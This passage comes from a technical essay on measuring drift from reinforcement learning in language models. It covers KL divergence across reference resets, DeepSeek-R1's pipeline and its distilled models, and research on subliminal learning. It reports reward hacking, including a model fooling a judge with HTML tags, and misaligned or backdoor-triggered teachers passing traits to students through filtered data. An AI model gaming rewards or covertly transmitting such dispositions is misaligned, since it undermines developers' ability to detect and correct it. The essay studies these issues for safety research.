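$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)/p}{\pi(y)}=-\ln p.$$

A pass rate of 50% corresponds to 0.69 nats, 10% to 2.30, and 1% to 4.61. Extra filters add to the total. If 40% of responses are correct and the developer rejects half of those as unreadable, 20% survive, which corresponds to 1.61 nats.

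The figure is the distance to the filtered data, and a model fine-tuned on that data moves the full distance only if it learns to reproduce the data exactly. If it does, a second round with the same filter would add no distance, because everything the new model produces would pass.

The divergence also depends on how pass rates vary between questions. If a model passes every question 15.5% of the time, filtering produces a divergence of 1.86 nats. If it passes half of them 30% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average pass rate is the same, but the average divergence is 2.90 nats. Hard questions therefore account for much of the divergence.

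### Ten small stages and a large total

Stages usually stop well before the optimum, so it is more realistic to treat them as a series of partial moves. Suppose a model shows some behavior in 1% of its responses. Each of ten stages multiplies the odds of the behavior by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, and the developer resets the reference after every stage. The table gives the KL divergence between rates of the behavior, in nats.

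| After stage | Rate | KL for this stage | Sum of stage KLs | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 6.9% | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| 6 | 16.9% | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 35.5% | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 60.0% | 0.031 | 0.152 | 2.093 |

The behavior has gone from rare to usual, yet no stage has moved the model more than about 0.031 nats from its own reference. All ten figures add up to only 0.15 nats, about a fourteenth of the actual divergence from the original model. Ten multiplications of this size would also raise the probability of each step in Byrnes's example from 10% to 94%, and that of the whole 20-step solution from 1 in 10²⁰ to 31%.

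Adding up the stage divergences is misleading because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change. Splitting a stage into two equal steps therefore gives each step about a quarter of the original divergence, so the sum falls by about half even though the final model is the same. With a hundred stages that each multiply the odds by e⁰·⁰⁵, the behavior still ends at 60%, but the stage divergences add up to only about 0.015 nats.

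Total variation does satisfy the triangle inequality. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is simply the change in the rate, 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Ackermann and colleagues use the two-outcome version, in which the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the rates. Applying it to each of the ten stages and adding the results gives 0.80. Unlike the sum of the KLs, this is a valid upper limit on the total change, though it is well above the actual change of 0.59.

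A developer who logged the KL divergence at each reset could therefore bound the change over the whole run, but the bound would be useless for most language model training. With 26 equal stages, the bounds for the stages add up to less than 1 only if each stage's KL divergence is below 0.003 nats per response. For R1-Zero, the change in AIME success rate alone implies a divergence of at least 0.96 nats over the run. If each stage's divergence were even a tenth of that, the bounds would add up to more than 1 and rule out nothing.

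The stages in the example all shift the odds in the same direction, which is the worst case. If five stages raise the odds and the next five lower them by the same factor, the behavior returns to 1%. The stage divergences then sum to about 0.05 nats, but the divergence from the start is zero. More generally, the exponents r/β from successive converged stages add, so different rewards can partly cancel. Something similar happened in ProRL's later runs. The third run ended with the model repeating its answers and failing to stop. NVIDIA then penalized responses that did not terminate properly, which shortened responses somewhat.

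The sum of the stage divergences can therefore be far too low or too high. Measuring how far the final model has moved requires comparing it directly with the original.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets worked only by weakening the penalty, a developer could get the same result by lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a summarization task, using SFT models with 0.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained against one reward model and judged the summaries with a second, stronger one as a stand-in for true quality. They reset the reference every 200 steps and used a β several times higher than in the runs without resets.

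The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. Resets also helped the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the smaller of two Qwen 2.5 models, but made almost no difference to the larger Qwen model, whose win rate was 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

No fixed β matched the resets on the 1-billion Pythia model. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in the i-th interval, so that the two methods would have the same optimum if every interval converged. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. In another comparison, a run with resets and β at 0.3 got about the same score from the training reward model as a run without resets and β at 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with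 resets scored much higher with the stronger judge.

The formula thus seems to describe how strongly training pushes a model toward higher reward, but not which of several high-scoring policies the model reaches. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that long intervals between resets lead to flatter optima, where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward and the reward model is more accurate. They also think a recent reference keeps the model near a good region it has already reached, which a schedule for β does not do. This result also counts against NVIDIA's explanation that resets help by stopping the KL term from dominating.

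The advantage did not appear on a second task, general instruction following with Qwen models. A fixed penalty did slightly better than resets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (27.6% against 27.1%) and clearly better for the 3-billion-parameter model (52.8% against 49.2%). Resets were half a percentage point ahead for the smallest model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason why resets might help. They construct a single-prompt problem where the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. Plain reinforcement learning can still drive the probability of the best responses close to zero while the average reward rises, and then need exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the model to get near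 the optimum.

With resets, the penalty can be strong. Each stage makes a small improvement that is easy to learn, and Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models that learn on top of frozen pretrained features, that the successive improvements reach the optimum. A strong penalty is therefore not evidence for the small-update argument if the developer resets the reference.

### No penalty, or a fixed one

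Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 to Lambert's list of recipes without a KL penalty. They count Kimi K2 among the recipes that kept the penalty, which conflicts with Lambert's account, but the two sources may define the penalty differently. According to Huang and colleagues, Kimi-style training fits the log ratio between policies to the reward, which has the effect of a KL penalty with resets without explicitly including one.

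Whether a model can do without the penalty depends partly on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. When a program checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% with no penalty and 72.4% with one. When another small language model judged them, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a similar run with a smaller model, the unpenalized model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags.

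Liu and colleagues argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to pretrained checkpoints, which need to change a lot before they reason well, whereas their own starting model already reasoned well. Pu and colleagues focus instead on the supply of data. They argue that training that uses each problem only once always has new material to explore, so it can do without the penalty, but an agent with few training tasks has to repeat them many times.

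Pu and colleagues' recipe, CANOPY, keeps the reference fixed throughout. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. There were only 90 training tasks, and the model attempted each task 32 times in each of 90 steps. They set β to 0.0001, as in ProRL.

Training went almost identically with and without the penalty for the first half. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the penalty and its development score stalled at 81.6, while the score of the run with the penalty kept rising to 87.3. On the main test set, removing the penalty lowered the score by 7.0 points. Pu and colleagues ran each variant only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the collapse fits their explanation that the penalty pulls the model back towards the broader range of behavior it started with.

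CANOPY does not contradict ProRL. Pu and colleagues compared training with a penalty toward a fixed reference to training without a penalty, and did not test resets. They also stopped after 90 steps, perhaps before the point at which NVIDIA's runs stalled. Because the reference is fixed, CANOPY's logged penalty measures the distance from the starting model. Pu and colleagues call this the base model, but Qwen3-14B had already been post-trained, so the penalty does not measure how far the agent is from the pretrained checkpoint.

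## DeepSeek-R1: two restarts from the pretrained checkpoint

R1-Zero was good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and made a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, instead of trying to fix R1-Zero with further training. It used R1-Zero only as a source of examples. Partway through R1's training, DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base again. R1 therefore inherited no weights from R1-Zero, whose training used about two-thirds of the project's computing.

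### The pipeline

DeepSeek calls the three intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

To make the cold-start data for Dev1, DeepSeek gathered several thousand reasoning prompts and sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero. Programs kept solutions with a correct final answer and a readable format, and rejected those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. DeepSeek then gave the original and rewritten versions as examples to a language model, which rewrote more of the data in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, polished the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and wrote a summary for the user. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this data to produce Dev1. DeepSeek describes the set as "thousands" of examples,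 while Lambert says it has more than 100,000.

DeepSeek next produced Dev2 by training Dev1 on mathematics, code, science and logic with the same reinforcement learning process as R1-Zero. If that process included the reset of the reference model every 400 steps, the KL penalty measured distance first from Dev1 and then from successive copies of the model in training, never from V3-Base.

This run also had a new reward for language consistency, equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek added it to the accuracy score, so a correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language would score 1.5, and a wrong answer with all its reasoning in the target language would score 1. In DeepSeek's trial on a smaller model, the reward kept the language stable and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

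For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from Dev2 and kept only correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference solution. It also filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set to produce Dev3.

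The combined set contains 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code account for 92% of the tokens. General samples make up 22% of the samples but only 6% of the tokens.

The last stage turned Dev3 into R1 with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Programs checked the reasoning problems as before. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added rewards from two networks trained on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness network scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness network scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek had seen reward hacking with the helpfulness network, whose scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, and this was a good reason to use it only briefly.

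### Where the second fine-tuning started

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base, not Dev2, on the 804,745 samples, according to Supplementary B.4.2 of *DeepSeek-R1*. For both the cold start and the second stage, it states, "we fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base for 2-3 epochs" (an epoch is one pass through the data). Secondary accounts disagree about which of the two models was used, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *VERIRL* (2025), a paper on training models to write code for chip design, also describe the second stage as starting anew from V3-Base.

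Wang and colleagues instead write in their survey that DeepSeek applied the second round to Dev2, the checkpoint from the first reinforcement learning stage. That would mean R1's weights went through four successive updates, but DeepSeek reports only two. Another survey, *DeepSeek* (2025), describes R1-Zero's algorithm as restricting deviation from V3-Base, which was true only until the first reset of the reference.

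### The two lineages

R1's weight lineage is short:

$$\text{V3-Base}\xrightarrow{\ \text{SFT}\ }\text{Dev3}\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }\text{R1}$$

DeepSeek-R1's data lineage is longer. In the next diagram, "text" means that DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on text from the model on the left.

$$\text{V3-Base}\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }\text{R1-Zero}\xrightarrow{\ \text{text}\ }\text{Dev1}\xrightarrow{\ \text{RL}\ }\text{Dev2}\xrightarrow{\ \text{text}\ }\text{Dev3}$$

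V3 is also part of R1's data lineage, since it rewrote the cold-start examples and supplied many of the general ones. *DeepSeek* notes that V3 had been through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. R1 was therefore shaped by reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, Dev2, V3 and R1 itself, but only the last of these updated the final R1's weights.

SFT probably caused nearly all of the change in weights from the pretrained checkpoint to DeepSeek-R1. Byrnes estimated that reinforcement learning contributes very little to the change in a model's weights unless the learning rates differ drastically. Here the learning rate seems to have been higher for SFT. DeepSeek's SFT started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and decayed to 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the company used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

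With the usual optimizers, the learning rate roughly limits how far each parameter moves in one update, so the average rate times the number of updates gives a crude upper limit on total movement. At 128 samples per update, two epochs of SFT take about 12,600 updates, compared with 1,700 steps in R1's final run. If the final run used a learning rate similar to the Qwen model's, the limit for SFT is about 100 times higher. Even if DeepSeek packed several samples into each long training sequence, the ratio would be about 17.

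This may support the second premise of the small-update argument less strongly than it appears to, because most of the text in the SFT stage came from Dev2, whose way of solving problems came in large part from reinforcement learning. By Byrnes's own rule, fine-tuning on such text counts as reinforcement learning, and so does nearly all of the change from V3-Base to R1.

### Scores at each stage

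DeepSeek tested all five models on the same benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems graded by difficulty.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

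The AIME score falls by 19 points between R1-Zero and Dev1 and then recovers. Someone who compared only R1-Zero and R1 would see a gain of 1.9 points and miss this drop. Instruction following and scores on the hard programming problems improve at every stage, so the history of drift would look different depending on the benchmark used to measure it.

DeepSeek started again from V3-Base to make Dev1, and again to make Dev3, so the five columns don't track one model through training. Only two pairs of neighboring columns show a model before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 15 points on AIME and 0.3 on IF-Eval between Dev1 and Dev2, and 1.7 and 5.2 between Dev3 and R1. The difference fits the rewards, because only the later run rewarded following general instructions, which it did for 400 steps.

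V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME attempts at the start of R1-Zero's run and Dev3 solved 78.1%, so 62.5 of the 64.2 points that separate V3-Base from R1 appeared during SFT. Dev3 learned from Dev2's successful attempts, and reinforcement learning had already taken V3-Base to about the same score without any examples in R1-Zero's run, so the gain should not be credited to imitating human reasoning. Dev3 outscored Dev2 by four points, which is plausible for a model trained on Dev2's correct answers and none of its mistakes.

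One change in the last run affected what the model was willing to do. An earlier version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored lower than V3 on short factual questions in Chinese (63.7 against 68.0), mainly because it refused to answer some of them after safety training. DeepSeek says R1 could have scored over 70 without that training. The preference rewards were used only in the final 400 steps, so a short period of reinforcement learning was apparently enough to make the model refuse noticeably more often. DeepSeek wanted more refusals of some kind, though perhaps not of these questions.

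### Reasoning edited to read like a person's

DeepSeek designed R1's reasoning to sound more human than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says users find first-person reasoning more engaging and calls its motive "primarily product-driven". For the cold start, it preferred reasoning that starts with understanding the problem and then includes reflection and verification. A published sample from the second fine-tuning set opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". For general prompts, DeepSeek asked for reasoning that first considers who the user is and what they need but have not said.

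*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the style may win unwarranted trust, and it attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. Marjanović and colleagues likewise warn that R1's human-like patterns may come from data curation and SFT. They had GPT-4o label 400 of R1's traces, inspected the labels, and found a regular structure: R1 restates the problem, reaches an interim answer, reconsiders it one or more times and then commits to a final one. DeepSeek selected for a similar structure in the cold-start data, so its presence in R1's traces is weak evidence about what R1 kept from pretraining.

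The resemblance can also be shallow. One problem asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 outputs "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", reaches the correct answer of three, and then repeatedly goes back over the meaning of "half that much". Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and don't think it indicates that R1 is monitoring its own progress as a person would.

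Edits to wording can greatly reduce the divergence from human-sounding text while leaving a model's choices alone. Let s be the strategy that a response y follows. The KL divergence between two models P and Q then splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s\,\|\,Q_s)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid s)\,\|\,Q(y\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term of the sum compares how often the models choose each strategy, and the second compares how they word a response once the strategy is fixed. In the earlier cheating example, the rise from 1% to 50% adds 1.61 nats to the first term. Suppose the model's odd wording adds 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, or 100 nats, to the second. If a new round of training makes the wording match the original model's, the total falls by 98%, from 101.6 nats to 1.6, even though the model still cheats half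 the time.

DeepSeek's edits were mostly of this kind. For the summaries, it instructed V3 to stay faithful to the original reasoning and add no new steps. The filters removed content only if it led to a wrong answer or was poorly presented, so a well-presented trace that reached the right answer by an unsound shortcut would have passed.

For the same reason, R1 cannot serve as an example in Byrnes's argument from legible reasoning, which assumes that the reward ignores the chain of thought. One of R1's rewards scored the language of its reasoning, another scored the reasoning's harmlessness, and filters kept unreadable traces out of the training data. R1-Zero had none of these, so its reasoning is the better test of his argument.

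### Five baselines for one model

R1's drift depends heavily on which model it is compared with. There are five main candidates, each suited to a different question. The last two columns of the table give the smallest average KL divergence per response, in nats, that is consistent with the two models' success rates, calculated in the same way as for R1-Zero's AIME scores.

| Baseline | What a comparison with R1 measures | AIME minimum | IF-Eval minimum |
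|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | All of R1's post-training | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| V3 | Training as a reasoning model instead of an ordinary assistant | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| R1-Zero | Edited examples, general data and preference rewards, compared with reinforcement learning alone | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Dev1 | Everything DeepSeek gained after the cold start | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Dev3 | The final reinforcement learning run | 0.001 | 0.008 |

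By AIME scores, R1 could be almost identical to R1-Zero, but by IF-Eval scores it is further from R1-Zero than from any other model in the table, and nearest to V3. These figures are only lower limits on the distance between models, so the final run may have changed R1 by more than the 0.001 for Dev3, in ways that AIME scores cannot detect.

R1 was not trained from the weights of V3, R1-Zero or Dev1, so comparing it with them does not measure how far any training run moved R1. V3 and R1 were trained separately from the same pretrained checkpoint. On DeepSeek's own safety questions, without the external filter the company runs on its service, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and V3 17.6%. The gap could come from R1's reinforcement learning, from its SFT data, or from something in V3's post-training that made V3 safer. Dev1 is the right baseline for Dev2, because Dev2's training started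 from Dev1.

That leaves V3-Base and Dev3, and the small-update argument depends on both. Its first premise is about a model with dispositions learned from human text, which is V3-Base. Its second is about the model that reinforcement learning starts from, which for R1's last run is Dev3. The argument works if these are the same model, as they were for R1-Zero. In R1, 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data separate them, and most of that data was written by a model that reinforcement learning had already changed. R1 could therefore be very close to Dev3 and still be far from V3-Base.

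The weights of R1 and V3-Base are public, so anyone can estimate R1's total drift from V3-Base. But DeepSeek's list of released models includes none of the Dev checkpoints, so only DeepSeek can work out how much of that drift happened after Dev3.

### What the restart removes and what it brings back

The return to V3-Base after Dev2 can be seen as a safeguard, whether or not DeepSeek meant it as one, because it discarded any unintended changes that SFT and reinforcement learning had made to Dev2's weights. Dev3 could not directly inherit a habit that Dev2 showed only in failed attempts, or only on kinds of task missing from the fine-tuning set. The restart also breaks the chain of weight updates that the forum contributor worried about, in which there are many stages and each is measured from the one before.

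On the other view, the restart undoes very little, because SFT trains V3-Base to become like Dev2. Write q for the distribution of the filtered responses and π for the model in training. SFT minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ln \pi(y\mid x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant},$$

so perfect training would give π = q on every prompt x in the set. The starting weights would then make no difference on those prompts. Nor would the model end up between V3-Base and Dev2, because q is Dev2's distribution with the failures removed, which puts it a further −ln p from Dev2 in the direction of the reward.

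The two views hold for different prompts. For mathematics and code, which make up nearly all of the tokens, the second is clearly more accurate, since Dev3 recovered all of Dev2's AIME performance and a little more. For prompts unlike anything in the set, the objective does not directly constrain the model. Its behavior depends on what V3-Base would have done and how the fine-tuning generalizes, including whether traits of Dev2 can pass through text that does not mention them.

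DeepSeek could separate these possibilities with a fairly simple experiment. It could fine-tune Dev2 itself on the same 804,745 samples and compare the result with Dev3 on tasks far from the training data, such as programming tasks where the model can edit the tests. If the two models cheated equally often, the restart would have made little difference, and R1 should be thought of as having gone through all the reinforcement learning in its data lineage. If the model made from Dev2 cheated more, the restart would have removed something that affected the model's behavior. DeepSeek reports no such comparison, and nobody else can make it without Dev2's weights.

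## The R1 distilled models: learning from a model changed by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used the 804,745 samples from Dev3's training to fine-tune six smaller models from other developers, which it released as the R1 distilled models. It gave them no reinforcement learning, so any measure of how much DeepSeek's reinforcement learning changed their weights would be zero. But most of the text they learned from came from a model that reinforcement learning had changed.

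### Six models, one data set

Four of the models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek trained each for two to three epochs. The table gives scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
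| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Even the smallest does far better on AIME than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3, although GPT-4o is well ahead of it on GPQA Diamond.

DeepSeek calls all six starting points base models, but Meta had already post-trained one of them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as an assistant. Comparing the distilled version with that checkpoint leaves out the changes from Meta's post-training.

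The name "R1 distilled" is also slightly misleading. One supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the samples as generated with R1, but the detailed account of the data attributes the reasoning samples to Dev2. If the detailed account is right, the six distilled models were trained on the same data as Dev3 from different starting weights, and none of that data came from a model that had been through R1's final run, which included a reward for harmlessness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) likewise found no documented safety training for the distilled models it studied.

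### Why their reinforcement learning drift is zero

Suppose an auditor defines reinforcement learning drift as the divergence between a model just before and just after its reinforcement learning stage. A distilled model that never had this stage has zero drift, because the two checkpoints are the same. The second premise of the small-update argument is then trivially true, but it doesn't explain how the model came to behave as it does.

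DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model, which started from the same checkpoint, scored 72.6 and 57.2. The distilled model has less reinforcement learning drift but much more of the skill that reinforcement learning was meant to produce.

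By Byrnes's rule for a company that trains on another company's reasoning traces, this fine-tuning counts as reinforcement learning.

Measuring from the original Qwen or Llama checkpoint would give the full size of the change but not its cause, because fine-tuning on solutions written by people could move a model just as far. Finding the cause requires knowing where the training data came from and having some idea of what a student picks up from its teacher's text. A trace that passes DeepSeek's filters for correctness and readability can still carry other tendencies of the model that wrote it.

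### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

1. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), such as "You love owls."
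2. The teacher produces unrelated material: number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
4. The experimenters fine-tune a student on what remains. A control student learns from the output of a model without the trait.
5. Both students answer neutral questions, such as what their favorite animal is.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students trained on the numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. It also describes transmission through code and mathematical reasoning. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned and removed numbers with negative associations from their output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned.

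Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when teacher and student started from the same model, and they proved a theorem that offers an explanation.

### The theorem and its assumptions

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) states the theorem for a teacher and student that share an initialization. If the student takes a single, small enough gradient step (one training update) on text the teacher produced, the step on average shifts the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the training prompts are about.

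A short calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + d the teacher's, with d small. The student takes one step of size η to raise the probability of text sampled from the teacher. On average, its parameters change by Δ ≈ ηFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output on the training prompts is to small changes in the parameters. Then

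$$d\cdot\Delta\;\approx\;\eta\,d^{\top}F\,d\;\approx\;2\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\;\ge\;0.$$

The student's step therefore has a component toward the teacher unless the teacher and the starting model give the same output on those prompts. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on some loss, d points down the gradient of that loss, so the student's step lowers the loss too, even if the training text never mentions the trait.

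The result also holds when the developer filters the teacher's output. Suppose a control student trains on the starting model's output for the same prompts, passed through the same filter. The calculation still works with F replaced by a similar matrix for the filtered text, so the difference between the two students' steps cannot point away from the teacher.

The theorem's assumptions are strict, though. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the result as local, meaning that it covers the student's first update but does not guarantee that later updates stay aligned with the teacher's change. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the fraction of that change the student recovers over many steps of distillation. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a teacher that gets its trait only from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the parameters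 unchanged. Many of the animal experiments used such teachers, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation.

### How much a shared starting point matters

A shared initialization is not necessary for subliminal learning, but it helps a great deal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from Pythia models, small pretrained models available in several versions. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely than every control to name the target animal.

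When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median rise among the successes was 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data, these figures fell to 47% and 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo, another model family, succeeded in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

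Biases seem to pass between model families more easily through richer text than through numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which open-ended answers carried biases between models such as Gemma and GPT, even after the answers were filtered by language models told what to look for. It also found that simple text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers, could identify the topic of the bias. This suggests the filters left traces of the topic in the text, so the transfer may not be strictly subliminal.

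### Replications and failures

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B and found larger effects for politicians. A control student answered "Donald Trump" about 0.06% of the time, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love him did so about 78% of the time. But the same Qwen model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training meant to favor them. Gemma showed a weaker effect overall, and Ministral-8B showed almost none.

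Other attempts failed more often. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompted teachers passed on a simple preference in only one of four models and did not pass on a more complex bias, that AI is superior to humans. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit substantially more.

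The sharpest criticism comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%.

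Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. However, their model had only 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues' Qwen model is more than forty times as large and closer to what developers use. *DeepSeek-R1* does not mention LoRA. If DeepSeek trained all of V3-Base's weights, Nief and colleagues' result is a reason to expect less hidden transfer than the owl experiment suggests.

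Testing a student only for the trait planted in its teacher may also miss a transfer that did happen. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students shift on traits related to the teacher's.

### Dispositions carried by correct answers

Favorite animals and random numbers are very different from DeepSeek's data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran the closest test so far, using ordinary reasoning problems and keeping only correct answers. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its assigned objective, and another to avoid the risk. On ManagerBench, a test of such choices, the first avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the second in 56.3%. The two versions scored nearly the same on knowledge and reasoning tests.

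The two modified teachers and an unmodified one then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher answered it correctly at least once, so the students were trained on the same questions and differed only in which teacher's answers they learned from. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Granite comes from a different developer, so its 23-point gap appeared without a shared initialization.

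Tang and Yen tried several ways to remove the effect. At about 2% of the tokens in each answer, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens did not help. The gap also remained when a different model paraphrased all the answers before training.

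Preference training afterwards made the students more averse to harm, but which teacher they had learned from still made a difference. Granite's rate rose from 28.1% to 65.5% if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and from 44.7% to 72.5% if it had learned from the unmodified one. The gap between the two shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen.

This is strong evidence that filtering for correct answers does not screen out dispositions, but the effect has limits. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, transfer was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. The teacher's willingness to comply with openly harmful requests did not transfer consistently in any setting. Tang and Yen also planted the disposition deliberately and appear to have trained the students with LoRA-style adapters, so the effect may differ in size in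 a developer's full training run.

The choice of which examples to keep can also pass on information about the teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), filtering removed 39% to 84% of the output of three biased teachers and almost none of the controls' output. As few as 22 of 60 prompts survived, so the selection could reflect the trait even if every remaining example looked harmless. The evidence that this happened was weak (p = 0.109). Tang and Yen ruled out this route in their experiment by using matched questions, but DeepSeek did not, because it kept whichever problems Dev2 could solve.

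### Applying the results to R1 and the distilled models

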